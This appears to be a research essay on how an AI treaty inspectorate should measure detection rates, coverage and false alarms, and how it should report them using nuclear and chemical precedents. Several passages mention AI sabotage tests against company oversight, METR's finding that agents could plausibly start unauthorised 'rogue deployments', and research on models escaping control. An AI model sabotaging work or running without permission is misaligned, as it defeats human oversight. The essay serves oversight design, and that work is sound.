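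ICAO's closest equivalent to a public performance figure is a 94% satisfaction rate for its safety activities among states that gave feedback. This is a doubtful measure for an inspectorate, since a government might be very satisfied with an auditor who missed its worst problem. Expert advisers had recommended a way to evaluate individual auditors' performance. ICAO replied that team leaders' reports and a technical review already do this, but it published no results from either.

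Financial evaluators have a stronger check. After an APG meeting adopts a country's evaluation, FATF and other assessment bodies can review it for quality and consistency before it is published. This lets outside experts question a rating that looks too generous compared with those of other countries. A review of weapons inspections by another organisation would be more independent than the IAEA's internal peer reviews, but the reviewers would need access to secret material.

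In its February 2003 report, UNMOVIC wrote that after three months of inspections it was fair to ask whether it had reached its full potential, and separately whether Iraq had cooperated and disarmed. On its own performance, it said that it had more resources and better tools than the previous UN inspectors in Iraq, but could still do more, for example by checking vehicles. These are sensible points about capacity, but they don't show how likely the inspectors were to find a hidden weapon.

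Euratom had reported that "material unaccounted for", the difference between the amount of nuclear material recorded in the books and the amount measured, was acceptable at nearly all installations. In a July 2002 resolution, the European Parliament asked the inspectors to explain and justify the margins of error in these figures, and to reduce them over time. The Parliament's *Euratom Safeguards Office. Report 1999-2000* (2002) summarises the resolution.

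The margin limits how small a loss inspectors can notice. Suppose a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakes and can measure it to within 1%. The uncertainty is then 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, so a thief could take enough for a weapon and the difference in the books might still be reported as "acceptable".

Parliament could ask this only because Euratom had published a report that mentioned the discrepancies. Parliament's committee also noticed that nobody independent had evaluated the inspectors' work since the Euratom Treaty of 1957, although the Commission had set up a group of experts in 2001 to review it. The inspectors may not have answered fully. The public summary of their next report again mentions discrepancies between the operators' evaluations and their own, and again omits the margins of error.

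## Which figures would show whether an AI inspectorate is doing its job?

The most useful figure would be the inspectors' detection rate, measured by planting violations and counting how many they find. Readers would also need to know how much of the relevant hardware the inspectors cover, because inspectors can't find violations at sites they don't check. Figures on delays, refused visits and unanswered questions would help explain the detection rate. These suggestions draw on recent proposals for verifying AI agreements and on problems with the IAEA's and OPCW's figures.

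### What would the inspectors check?

Most proposals concentrate on the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models, since a building full of chips is easier to find than a stolen file or a new algorithm. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Owners would declare their chips and what they did with them. Inspectors would then have four questions to answer:

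- Did the declared work take place as described?
- Did that work, and the model it produced, comply with the rules?
- Did anyone use a known data centre for undeclared work?
- Does anyone have a hidden data centre or a large hidden stock of chips?

Inspectors could check declared work by repeating some of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. It provides for continuous checks on chip use at declared sites and for rerunning declared work to see whether the declarations were accurate. If the treaty's technical body can't rule out prohibited use, the operator has to switch the chips off.

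*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to inspect a data centre's traffic after the fact. Devices on the centre's cables would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data going in and out. An auditor could later demand the original data, confirm that it matched the fingerprint and test it for compliance in a secure facility.

To check chip inventories, inspectors could start from factory records, because a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). They would also have to check that chips stayed where their owners had declared them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests jointly monitoring the gates of data centres and pointing security cameras at the chips.

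*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals of this kind. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations, and three the rerunning of declared work. An agreement could also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, but an inspectorate would find it much harder to say what share of the world's research it had covered.

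Many of the technical tools aren't ready. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. In the review *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. An early inspectorate would therefore depend heavily on visits, so its figures would have to show how good those visits were.

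### Coverage

Coverage is the share of sites, chips or training runs that inspectors checked in a given period. The total is hard to establish. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry using mostly public sources. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips Epoch AI counted worldwide, it traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for the largest buildings. An inspectorate with similar results could truthfully report that it had traced most of the world's chips without knowing where most of them were.

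The inspectorate should report the number of missing chips as well as the percentage it has found, because even a very high percentage can leave many chips unaccounted for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed deal between the United States and China, whose designers estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of Epoch AI's total would be about 300,000 chips, enough for 30 secret data centres of 10,000 chips each, which is roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably pick out.

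An inspectorate can also inflate its coverage by visiting many small sites near its office. Counting the chips at inspected sites, rather than the number of sites, would remove most of that temptation.

Fixing the number of visits can also help the inspected party cheat. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a contest in which that party can count the inspector's visits and choose when to break the rules. If a state knows that inspectors have only ten visits a year, then after the tenth it can break the rules without facing another inspection until January. The inspectorate could avoid this by keeping a few visits in reserve, though its coverage for the year would look slightly worse.

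### Timeliness and inspection goals

Timeliness is the time between the start of a violation and its discovery. The acceptable delay depends on what the agreement bans. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a thousandfold difference.

Suppose someone secretly used 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. They would exceed the strictest limit in about three days and the loosest in about eight years. Yearly visits would be far too infrequent to catch them in time under the strictest limit, but frequent enough under the loosest.

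Since real violations should be rare, the inspectorate would mostly have to report delays it can observe, such as the time between checks at a site or the time inspectors took to arrive after something looked wrong. The share of checks completed within the time limit, reported together with the longest delay, would be better than an average, which can hide the cases that matter. If 19 checks take a week each and one takes a year, the average is only about three and a half weeks. Managers could still make delays look shorter by measuring from when they formally open a case instead of when an inspector first notices a problem.

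Good records would make late visits more useful. If a prohibited training run lasts three months and inspectors come on one random day that year, they have a one-in-four chance of arriving while it is under way. If fingerprints of the data were stored, inspectors might still discover the run afterwards, which could be enough to punish the violator but too late to stop the model from being trained.

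The limits would also go out of date. According to AMC Insights (2026), AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need continuous revision. After each revision, the inspectorate's results would not be comparable with those of earlier years unless it also reported how it would have done under the old limits.

Goal attainment would be the share of sites where inspectors met their goals, as it was at the IAEA, but the size of a violation would be measured in chips or computing instead of nuclear material. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad aims for AI into claims that someone can check. Someone must also decide how sure inspectors need to be, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats as a political choice in designing a system. Baker and colleagues give 90% confidence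 as an example of what a verifier might accept.

Easy goals or excluded sites could inflate this score too, so governments should approve the goals in advance, and the inspectorate should report the number of excluded sites and the reason for each exclusion alongside the score. The score also needs a clear definition of failure, which the OPCW's 100% score lacks.

### Refused access and open questions

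An inspectorate should report how many requests it made and how often states refused them or made inspectors wait longer than the rules allow. These figures would show obstruction that a count of completed visits leaves out. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach of procedure in its own right, which would give states a stronger reason to let inspectors in.

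A low number of refusals is ambiguous, because inspectors may never have asked for anything a state might want to withhold. Two refusals among 50 requests to see unusual rooms or private records would be more reassuring than no refusals among 200 routine requests. Reporting routine and unusual requests separately would help. The inspectorate should also give the reason for each refusal, because an inspector may have asked for more than the agreement permits.

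These figures matter particularly because politics can stop a technically sound inspection. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political. Tests of the inspectors' skill would probably take place at sites whose owners cooperate, so they wouldn't measure these obstacles.

Open questions are discrepancies that inspectors have raised and nobody has yet explained. Their age matters as much as their number. An inspectorate with 12 open questions at the end of the year may be working normally if it raised them all in November, but it is probably stuck if it has had the same 12 for five years.

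An inspectorate can most easily reduce this figure by accepting weak explanations or not raising questions. Reporting how each case ended would make this more visible, by showing whether inspectors had seen new evidence, repeated a measurement or taken the state's word for it. Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful responses to an ambiguous finding: asking for clarification, investigating further, demanding more intrusive checks, then a temporary shutdown of the chips, and imposing partial penalties. The inspectorate could report how many cases had reached each stage. If old cases never went beyond requests for clarification, governments would have good reason to ask why.

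### What can readers conclude from a clean year?

Suppose an agreement covers 40 declared data centres, and operators are breaking the rules at two of them. Each year inspectors visit ten sites, chosen at random. The chance that both violating sites are among the 30 they don't visit is (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or about 56%. So they have about a 44% chance each year of visiting at least one violating site.

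Inspectors may also overlook a violation at a site they visit. If they find it on 80% of their visits to a violating site, the chance that they detect at least one of the two violators in a year is about 36%, including the small chance that they visit both sites and get two opportunities. The inspectorate could therefore accurately report that its inspectors find four out of five violations at the sites they visit, even though it would miss both violators in most years.

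Suppose a government thinks, before an annual inspection, that there is a 10% chance that such a violation exists. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve a violation, and the inspectors would miss about 64 of them. The other 900 would also produce clean reports, as long as there are no false alarms. So about 64 of the 964 clean reports, or 6.6%, would conceal a violation. A clean report after a year of inspections would therefore reduce the government's estimate by only about a third.

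With a detection rate of 90%, inspectors would miss ten of the 100 violations, and the remaining chance would be about 1.1%. The table shows what reaching that rate would require.

| Sites visited | Chance of finding the violation on a visit | Overall detection rate | Remaining chance of violation after a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 40 | 80% | 36% | 6.6% |
| 10 of 40 | 100% | 44% | 5.8% |
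| 10 of 20 suspicious sites, which include both violators | 80% | 65% | 3.8% |
| 20 of 40 | 80% | 64% | 3.8% |
| 34 of 40 | 80% | 90% | 1.1% |

Better inspectors alone don't help much here, because even perfect ones can't find violations at sites they don't visit. Information that narrows the search to the right 20 sites helps about as much as doubling the number of visits.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar calculation for company audits. An auditor who examines eight of 20 controls, and recognises a fault 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one audit and about 69% over three yearly audits. The paper concludes that companies should improve detection or choose the controls more cleverly instead of adding auditors. The advice about choosing also applies to the 40 data centres, but better detection helps only up to the 44%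 limit.

Several clean years are more convincing than one. If the violation continues and inspectors draw a fresh random sample each year, they have about a 74% chance of finding it within three years. Three clean reports would lower the government's suspicion from 10% to about 2.8%. But a prohibited training run could end long before the three years are up. The calculation also assumes that each year's inspection has an independent chance of finding the violation, and if inspectors have no method for recognising a certain kind of violation, they will miss it every year.

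The starting figure of 10% is a judgement, and governments would disagree about it. A government that started with a 30% suspicion would still have a suspicion of about 21% after a clean year at the 36% detection rate. The inspectorate could report the detection rate and let each government combine it with its own suspicions, without needing to settle the disagreement.

The detection rate would also influence whether states cheat. In a simple model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, someone obeys a rule if obeying costs less than the loss they would suffer if caught, multiplied by the chance of being caught. That loss has to be almost three times the cost of obeying at 36% detection, but only slightly larger than the cost at 90%.

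All of this concerns declared sites. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the system is roughly as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would detect 90% of violations at declared sites but only 20% of hidden data centres, the relevant figure is 20%. A year in which inspectors found no violations would then lower a 10% suspicion of cheating only to about 8%. Reporting a single average for both detection rates would make the inspectorate look much more effective than it was.

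### How many seeded tests would be enough?

The 80% detection rate in the example is an assumption. An inspectorate could measure the actual rate with seeded tests, in which a separate team plants violations without telling the inspectors. With the owner's consent, the team might leave a few undeclared chips in a data centre or put an inconsistency into some training records. The detection rate is the share of planted cases that inspectors find.

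If inspectors find all ten planted violations in a test, we can say with 95% confidence only that their true detection rate is at least 74%. Inspectors who detect 74% of violations would still find all ten about 5% of the time, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. For inspectors who find all *n* planted violations, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/*n*).

Factories use the same method to decide how many products to test. Jose (2023), in a column for Quality Digest, gives the equivalent formula, by which 59 tests without a failure support a claim of 95% reliability. *Rules of Three and Five* (Jose, 2017) explains a shortcut, which is to divide three by the number of tests to get the highest plausible failure rate. For 30 tests, that is 10%.

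| Cases planted | Cases found | Share found | True detection rate is at least (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 30 | 30 | 100% | 90% |
| 30 | 29 | 97% | 85% |
| 30 | 27 | 90% | 76% |
| 59 | 59 | 100% | 95% |

An inspectorate that makes ten visits a year would need about six years to run 59 tests, even if someone planted a case at every site it visited. It could pool several years' results, but its inspectors might change during that time. AMC Insights puts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an AI inspectorate could lose its best staff quickly.

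Smaller tests are more practical. The test team could plant errors in declarations, training logs or chip counts, and run dozens of these tests a year. But each would measure only one step of an inspection. If the inspectorate ran 60 tests, 15 on each of the four questions from Baker and colleagues, and found every planted error, it could claim a detection rate of at least 95% overall but only 82% for any one question. The separate rates matter more than the overall rate because violators can choose the weakest part of the inspection.

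A seeded test at a visited site also measures only what happens during a visit. In the 40-site example, raising the success rate on visits from 80% to 95% would increase overall detection from 36% to 42%. Readers would need the coverage figure beside the test result to see how little overall detection had improved.

Analysts can practise finding hidden data centres on real ones whose locations the testers already know. Koopmanschap and Barten describe such a test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need, and missed all four smaller ones. Reporting the results by size is useful because a combined score would have hidden this difference. But four cases are too few to measure how often the program finds small sites. Missing all four shows, with 95% confidence, only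 that it would find fewer than about 53% of small sites.

The inspectorate would have to report every test, including those that went badly. Inspectors with a true detection rate of 80% have only an 11% chance of finding ten cases out of ten. If managers could run five batches of ten and report the best one, they would have a 43% chance of a perfect score. The test team should therefore fix the number of tests in advance, and it shouldn't answer to the managers whose work it tests.

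### Why false alarms belong beside the detection rate

An inspector can fail by missing a violation or by reporting one that doesn't exist. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes inspection models that include both errors. The false alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that inspectors flag as violations.

Even a low false-alarm rate can cause trouble when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors wrongly flag 2% of the compliant sites they visit in the 40-site example. If every site were compliant, they would raise at least one alarm in about 18% of years. With the same 10% starting suspicion, fewer than one in four of the years with an alarm would involve a real violation. Governments might ignore the alarms, or punish a state that had done nothing wrong.

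Inspectors can nearly always find more violations by becoming more suspicious. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) calculates the effect for an imaginary organisation whose staff have to check work without their usual software. The staff detect 50% of errors if they wrongly flag 5% of the good work, and 79% if they wrongly flag 20%, although they are equally skilled in both cases. A rising detection rate therefore shows that inspectors are improving only if the false alarm rate stayed the same.

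False alarms are hard to measure from real inspections, because a state that denies an accusation may be lying. The test team would have to mix many carefully checked clean cases with the planted ones. For Gan and Gan's organisation, 100 planted and 100 clean cases give only a rough estimate of skill, and increasing the clean cases to 400 reduces the margin of error by about a third.

An inspectorate could also keep its false-alarm rate near zero by accusing nobody. Reporting the false-alarm and detection rates from the same tests would prevent this, since inspectors who flagged nothing would also miss every planted violation.

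### Would planted cases resemble real evasion?

Planted cases would probably be easier to find than a serious attempt to cheat. A test team has limited time, works with the owner's permission and can plant only the kinds of violation it has thought of. A state may have years to prepare, an intelligence service and knowledge of what inspectors look for. As Gan and Gan note, planted cases measure detection only for the kinds of error in the test. A 95% detection rate in such tests is therefore better evidence that inspectors can find familiar violations than that they can find inventive ones.

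Planted cases could also be harder to find than real violations in some ways. A large violation would need staff, electricity and money, any of which might give it away. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among their six ways of checking an agreement. A few planted chips would involve no worried employee who might contact the inspectors, so the test would not measure how much those methods help.

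*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes a similar proposal for AI companies. It suggests telling an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and reporting the percentage of attempts that the company's oversight catches, overall and for each type of task. It rates the feasibility as low to moderate, partly because the test environment has to mirror real work, and warns that such experiments don't quite measure the oversight a company achieves in practice.

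An inspectorate could make its tests more realistic by having outside specialists design some of them and by changing the cases each year. It should report results separately for easy and difficult cases, so that it can't improve its score by planting more easy ones. If a real violation later came to light, the inspectorate could also check whether its inspectors had visited the site and what they had concluded. There would hopefully be few such cases, but unlike the planted ones, they would not have been designed for inspectors to find.

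Confidentiality would also limit how realistic a test could be. An article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. It argues that each increase in assurance may expose valuable secrets, while protecting those secrets leaves some uncertainty. If inspectors normally see only a pass or fail result from a sealed system, they should see only that in the test, because a test that let them read all the records would measure a power they don't have.

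The test team should also switch off the inspectors' automated tools occasionally. In another of Gan and Gan's model calculations, an organisation with excellent checking software finds 99.3% of errors while the software works. But it stops giving its staff regular practice, and they find only 21.5% when the software first fails. Staff with less informative software keep more of their skill and find 75% when it fails. An AI inspectorate would probably rely on similar software to read logs and satellite images. Tests run only with the software working wouldn't show whether the inspectors could still do the job without it.

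## Who should see an AI inspectorate's reports, and how soon?

Every member government should receive an AI inspectorate's full report every three months, and the public should get a shorter version a month later. Only a small annex of technical secrets needs to stay restricted for long. No treaty or agency has adopted this proposal, which is based on the nuclear and chemical precedents, a draft AI treaty, and the terms on which outside evaluators now work inside AI companies.

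### Who would control the reports under the draft treaty?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by MIRI researchers, proposes a technical body to coordinate verification and an Executive Council to supervise it. At first the Council has only two members, the United States and China. It appoints the Director-General, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections. Both must agree before the Council takes any new step, and either can veto the technical body's decisions.

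The two most important inspected states would therefore have much more control over the inspectors than any single state has at the IAEA, where the Board has 35 members. If sending out a report counted as a decision of the technical body, either of them could block a report that criticised it.

Negotiators could prevent this by requiring the reports in the agreement, with fixed dates and a list of figures to include, so that nobody has to decide whether to issue them. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly does this. It requires general reports to governments on the results and effectiveness of verification, but it doesn't specify how to measure effectiveness.

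The MIRI researchers leave many details to later annexes, and point out that the NPT similarly left each state to settle the specifics of its inspections separately with the IAEA. Reporting would be a bad subject to postpone, because the IAEA's Secretariat could drop goal attainment from the SIR without a treaty amendment.

The draft also gives special consideration to the two powers' own efforts to verify compliance. The two powers could compare the inspectors' findings with their own intelligence, while most other members would have only the report. Because the MIRI researchers want nearly every country to join, these members would make up most of the governments relying on the inspectorate.

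### Few states to hide among

The IAEA can report that three of 183 states restricted access without naming them. An AI inspectorate could rarely offer that much anonymity. If it covered only the United States and China and reported three refused visits, the US government could subtract its own refusals to find China's. Adding countries would help only if they also had large data centres.

Comparing successive reports would reveal even more. If a company declares its first big data centre in spring and the number of open questions then rises from two to six, readers will suspect that company. Careful readers could identify Libya this way in the IAEA's much longer lists.

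METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each company, then published one report on all four. The companies could ask METR to make a finding anonymous. But an outsider guessing at random which company a finding concerns has a one-in-four chance of being right, and a company that knows the finding isn't about itself has only three candidates left.

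METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies. An inspectorate couldn't be so discreet, because governments would join the agreement partly to find out whether the others were complying.

Seeded tests largely avoid this problem. The planted violations are fake, so an inspectorate can publish how many its inspectors found without accusing any state or company. That number is the most useful figure for judging the inspectors, and one of the easiest to publish when there are few parties.

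### Secrets that could spread the technology

A detailed account of how a company trained a model could help a competitor train a similar one, whereas knowing how much plutonium a store holds doesn't help anyone make it. Under an agreement that limits AI, publishing such an account could spread the capability that governments were trying to contain.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about computing and training as examples of what the company can't share publicly. Such limits greatly affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other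 AI developers move faster. That is a good reason to withhold information, but a company could easily apply it too broadly.

A treaty might keep these secrets sensitive for longer. When companies are racing, a training method loses value as rivals overtake it. If a treaty stopped progress, the best method from before the halt could remain dangerous throughout the halt. An inspectorate therefore couldn't assume that every document becomes harmless after ten years.

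Most of the information readers need to judge inspectors wouldn't help anyone train a model. It includes the number of refused visits, how long questions have stayed open, and the results of seeded tests.

### Why a yearly report would be too slow

The delay between an event and the report on it is the time left in the reporting period plus the time taken to write and issue the report. The table assumes that events are spread evenly over the period.

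| Schedule | Longest delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, public after six months (roughly the IAEA's Safeguards Statement) | 18 months | 12 months |
| Yearly, to governments after four months (roughly the SIR) | 16 months | 10 months |
| Quarterly, after one month | 4 months | 2.5 months |
| Quarterly, on the last day (UNMOVIC in February 2003) | 3 months | 1.5 months |

AMC Insights put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, so the technology could already have changed by the time a government read about a problem in an annual report like the SIR. METR had a similar concern about its own findings. It judged that AI agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially within months,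 and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

More frequent reports give less reliable detection rates because each covers fewer tests. Sixty seeded tests a year leave only 15 for each quarter, too few to support a claim of a 95% detection rate even if inspectors find every planted violation. The inspectorate should therefore report events quarterly and calculate detection rates over a full year.

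### What AI companies have agreed to

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language news report, describes the terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

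Yet Anthropic had the right to redact *any* non-public information from the assessment that METR published three weeks later. The two sets of terms are hard to reconcile unless that assessment had its own agreement. Either way, governments drafting a treaty should specify which reports a redaction rule covers.

OpenAI chose the four outside assessors described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication. One assessor, Apollo Research, studies whether models try to escape human control. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, which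 Apollo calls "meta-transparency", as essential to the arrangement.

Another assessor, the non-profit research lab Transluce, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about redactions.

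| Evaluator and company | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can tell the public about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | Any non-public information; a company could also withdraw silently before approving what METR could disclose | Whether redactions mattered to the conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic, assessment of November 2026 | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
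| METR at Anthropic, terms of October 2026 | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Whether the redactions are justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information; unconfirmed information from employees | How these limits affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information; all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | What access OpenAI refused, and whether the limits affected the conclusions |

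An inspectorate could copy several of these terms. The best is probably Transluce's plan to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Readers could then recognize obstruction even if the evidence were withheld from them.

The ban on publishing results about internal models would seriously weaken a treaty. A government or company that broke a limit on training might never release the model, so a report covering only released models could miss the violation.

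Apollo's rule on employees would also cause trouble for an inspectorate. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from a careless remark by someone who misunderstood a project, but an inspected state could use the same rule to suppress a whistleblower's account by refusing to confirm it. An inspectorate should instead publish the state's reply beside its own finding, much as the IAEA circulated Iran's explanatory note.

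Critics of OpenAI's programme make the more basic complaint that assessors can't report what they never see. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

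These evaluators also have access only by invitation, which the companies can decline to renew. The terms are evidence of what some companies will tolerate voluntarily, not of what a government would accept or what an inspectorate with legal powers should settle for.

### A report in three layers

The dates and time limits below are judgements and could reasonably be somewhat longer or shorter.

| | Public report | Full report | Restricted annex |
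|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Everyone | All member governments | A technical panel; each state can read the passages about itself |
| Contents | Conclusions by state, coverage, lowest detection rate, false alarm rate, totals for refusals and open questions, states with long-unresolved refusals | All of that, plus each refusal and open question by state, the states' replies, and how inspectors followed up missed tests | Training methods, weaknesses not yet fixed, detection rates for each type of violation, information from intelligence agencies |
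| When readers get it | Two months after each quarter | One month after each quarter, with urgent notices in between | With the full report |
| Who can request a redaction | The state concerned, for itself or its companies | The same | Intelligence suppliers, to protect a source's identity |
| Permitted grounds | Help to other AI developers, personal or customer data, site security, protection of sources | The same | Protection of sources only |
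| Who reviews requests | An independent reviewer | The same | The same |
| When the text becomes public | At once | After one year | When the reviewer finds that a passage is no longer sensitive |

Inspectors would write the full account first and then move sensitive passages into a more restricted layer. Everything except the identity of an intelligence source would appear in at least one of the three layers.

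The shorter versions could omit material but couldn't sound more certain than the full report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what can go wrong without this rule. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of two. Privately, it gave a central estimate only slightly under two, and it suspected the real figure was lower but considered one above two plausible. The public statement may have been correct, but readers couldn't see how close the estimate was to two or how uncertain it was.

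### Would the public report help cheats?

A potential violator can use a published detection rate to judge the risk of being caught. If inspectors catch 90% of violations on three routes and 20% on a fourth, a violator who knows which route is weak faces a 20% risk. One who picks a route at random faces an average risk of 72.5%. Publishing all four rates would therefore reduce deterrence.

Publishing only the average would hide the weakest route from everyone outside the technical panel. The inspectorate could instead publish the lowest rate, 20%, without saying which route it belongs to. Governments and voters would learn that the system had a serious gap, and the technical panel would know where. A violator might still guess the route, particularly if hidden data centres are the obvious weak point, but it would have to act without knowing whether the guess was right.

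In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists don't have to trust the evaluators' judgement. If the public sees only a verdict, it can't easily tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions to protect intellectual property.

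Once a type of seeded test has gone out of use, the inspectorate could publish the planted evidence, the inspectors' conclusions and the marks the test team gave them. A case built from invented records would contain no company secrets. Outsiders could then judge some of the inspectors' work, although they still couldn't check the evidence behind a finding about a real state.

### Why not publish the full report at once?

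Dozens of governments would hold the full report, so some copies would probably leak, as several SIRs have. Inspectors should plan for this by putting anything that would do lasting harm if leaked in the annex. A reader could then fairly ask why the public should wait a year for the rest.

The delay gives states time to answer questions before the public reads about them. A missing batch of chips may turn out to be a clerical error. If every question were sure to be front-page news within weeks, inspectors might ask fewer questions, and states might send lawyers to answer them. These reasons are fairly weak, so the delay is only a year.

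Refused visits should be disclosed sooner. If a refusal was still unresolved after 90 days, the public report would name the state, following ICAO's rule for serious safety concerns. Some governments might stay out of the agreement because of this, and ICAO's experience with aviation is a poor guide to how many would. But with so few inspected states, readers would probably guess the name anyway, and an official account that includes the state's reason would be fairer than a rumour.

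### Should urgent findings wait for the next quarter?

Even quarterly reports could come too late to respond to a prohibited training run. As calculated earlier, 10,000 H100 chips could exceed the strictest proposed limit in about three days. The inspectorate should therefore notify every member government within a week if a state refuses access or inspectors find strong signs of a prohibited run. The notice wouldn't always come in time to stop the training, but governments could still act before anyone made much use of the model.

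A hasty notice might start a diplomatic crisis over a broken sensor, so it should be limited to what inspectors asked for, what they observed and how the state replied, without a verdict on compliance. If inspectors still needed to make a surprise visit, they could send the notice afterwards. UNMOVIC similarly named sites only after inspectors had visited them.

Quarterly reports would also take staff away from inspections. The inspectorate could limit three of the four to new refusals, open questions and changed conclusions, and do the longer analysis once a year.

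### Who decides what to redact?

States would have ten working days to request redactions, and the inspectorate would publish on schedule if they missed the deadline. METR gave companies a week's notice of its industry report but no right to approve it. The companies had already agreed which of their non-public information METR could use, so an inspectorate starting from a fresh draft might need to allow slightly longer.

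A state could remove material from a report only for reasons on a fixed list. Embarrassment wouldn't be one of them, and no reason on the list would let a state hide the number of refused visits or the inspectors' own results. Some cases would still be hard to judge, such as when a state says that revealing the size of a data centre's power supply would help competitors but really wants to hide how many chips are there.

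An independent reviewer would read the complete text and decide whether to restore anything that had been removed. A partial precedent is METR's March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its AI model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) read the report without redactions and publicly assessed how much Anthropic had removed and whether its reasons were good, but METR couldn't restore the missing text.

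Another review shows why it helps to have an outsider compare a public claim with the evidence behind it. METR (2026) used non-public material to examine Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, but found the company's own evidence inadequate. It also discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". When Anthropic planned to correct its report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, so readers could see what had changed. An inspectorate should likewise publish both versions when a state's comments lead it to change a finding.

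Powerful states may object to letting an unelected reviewer overrule them about their own secrets. Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could veto a reviewer who belonged to the technical body. Placing the reviewer outside that body would avoid this. The Executive Council could still overturn a decision to publish, but only if both countries agreed, and it would have to announce the reversal. The two might sometimes agree to protect each other, but at least the other members would know about it.

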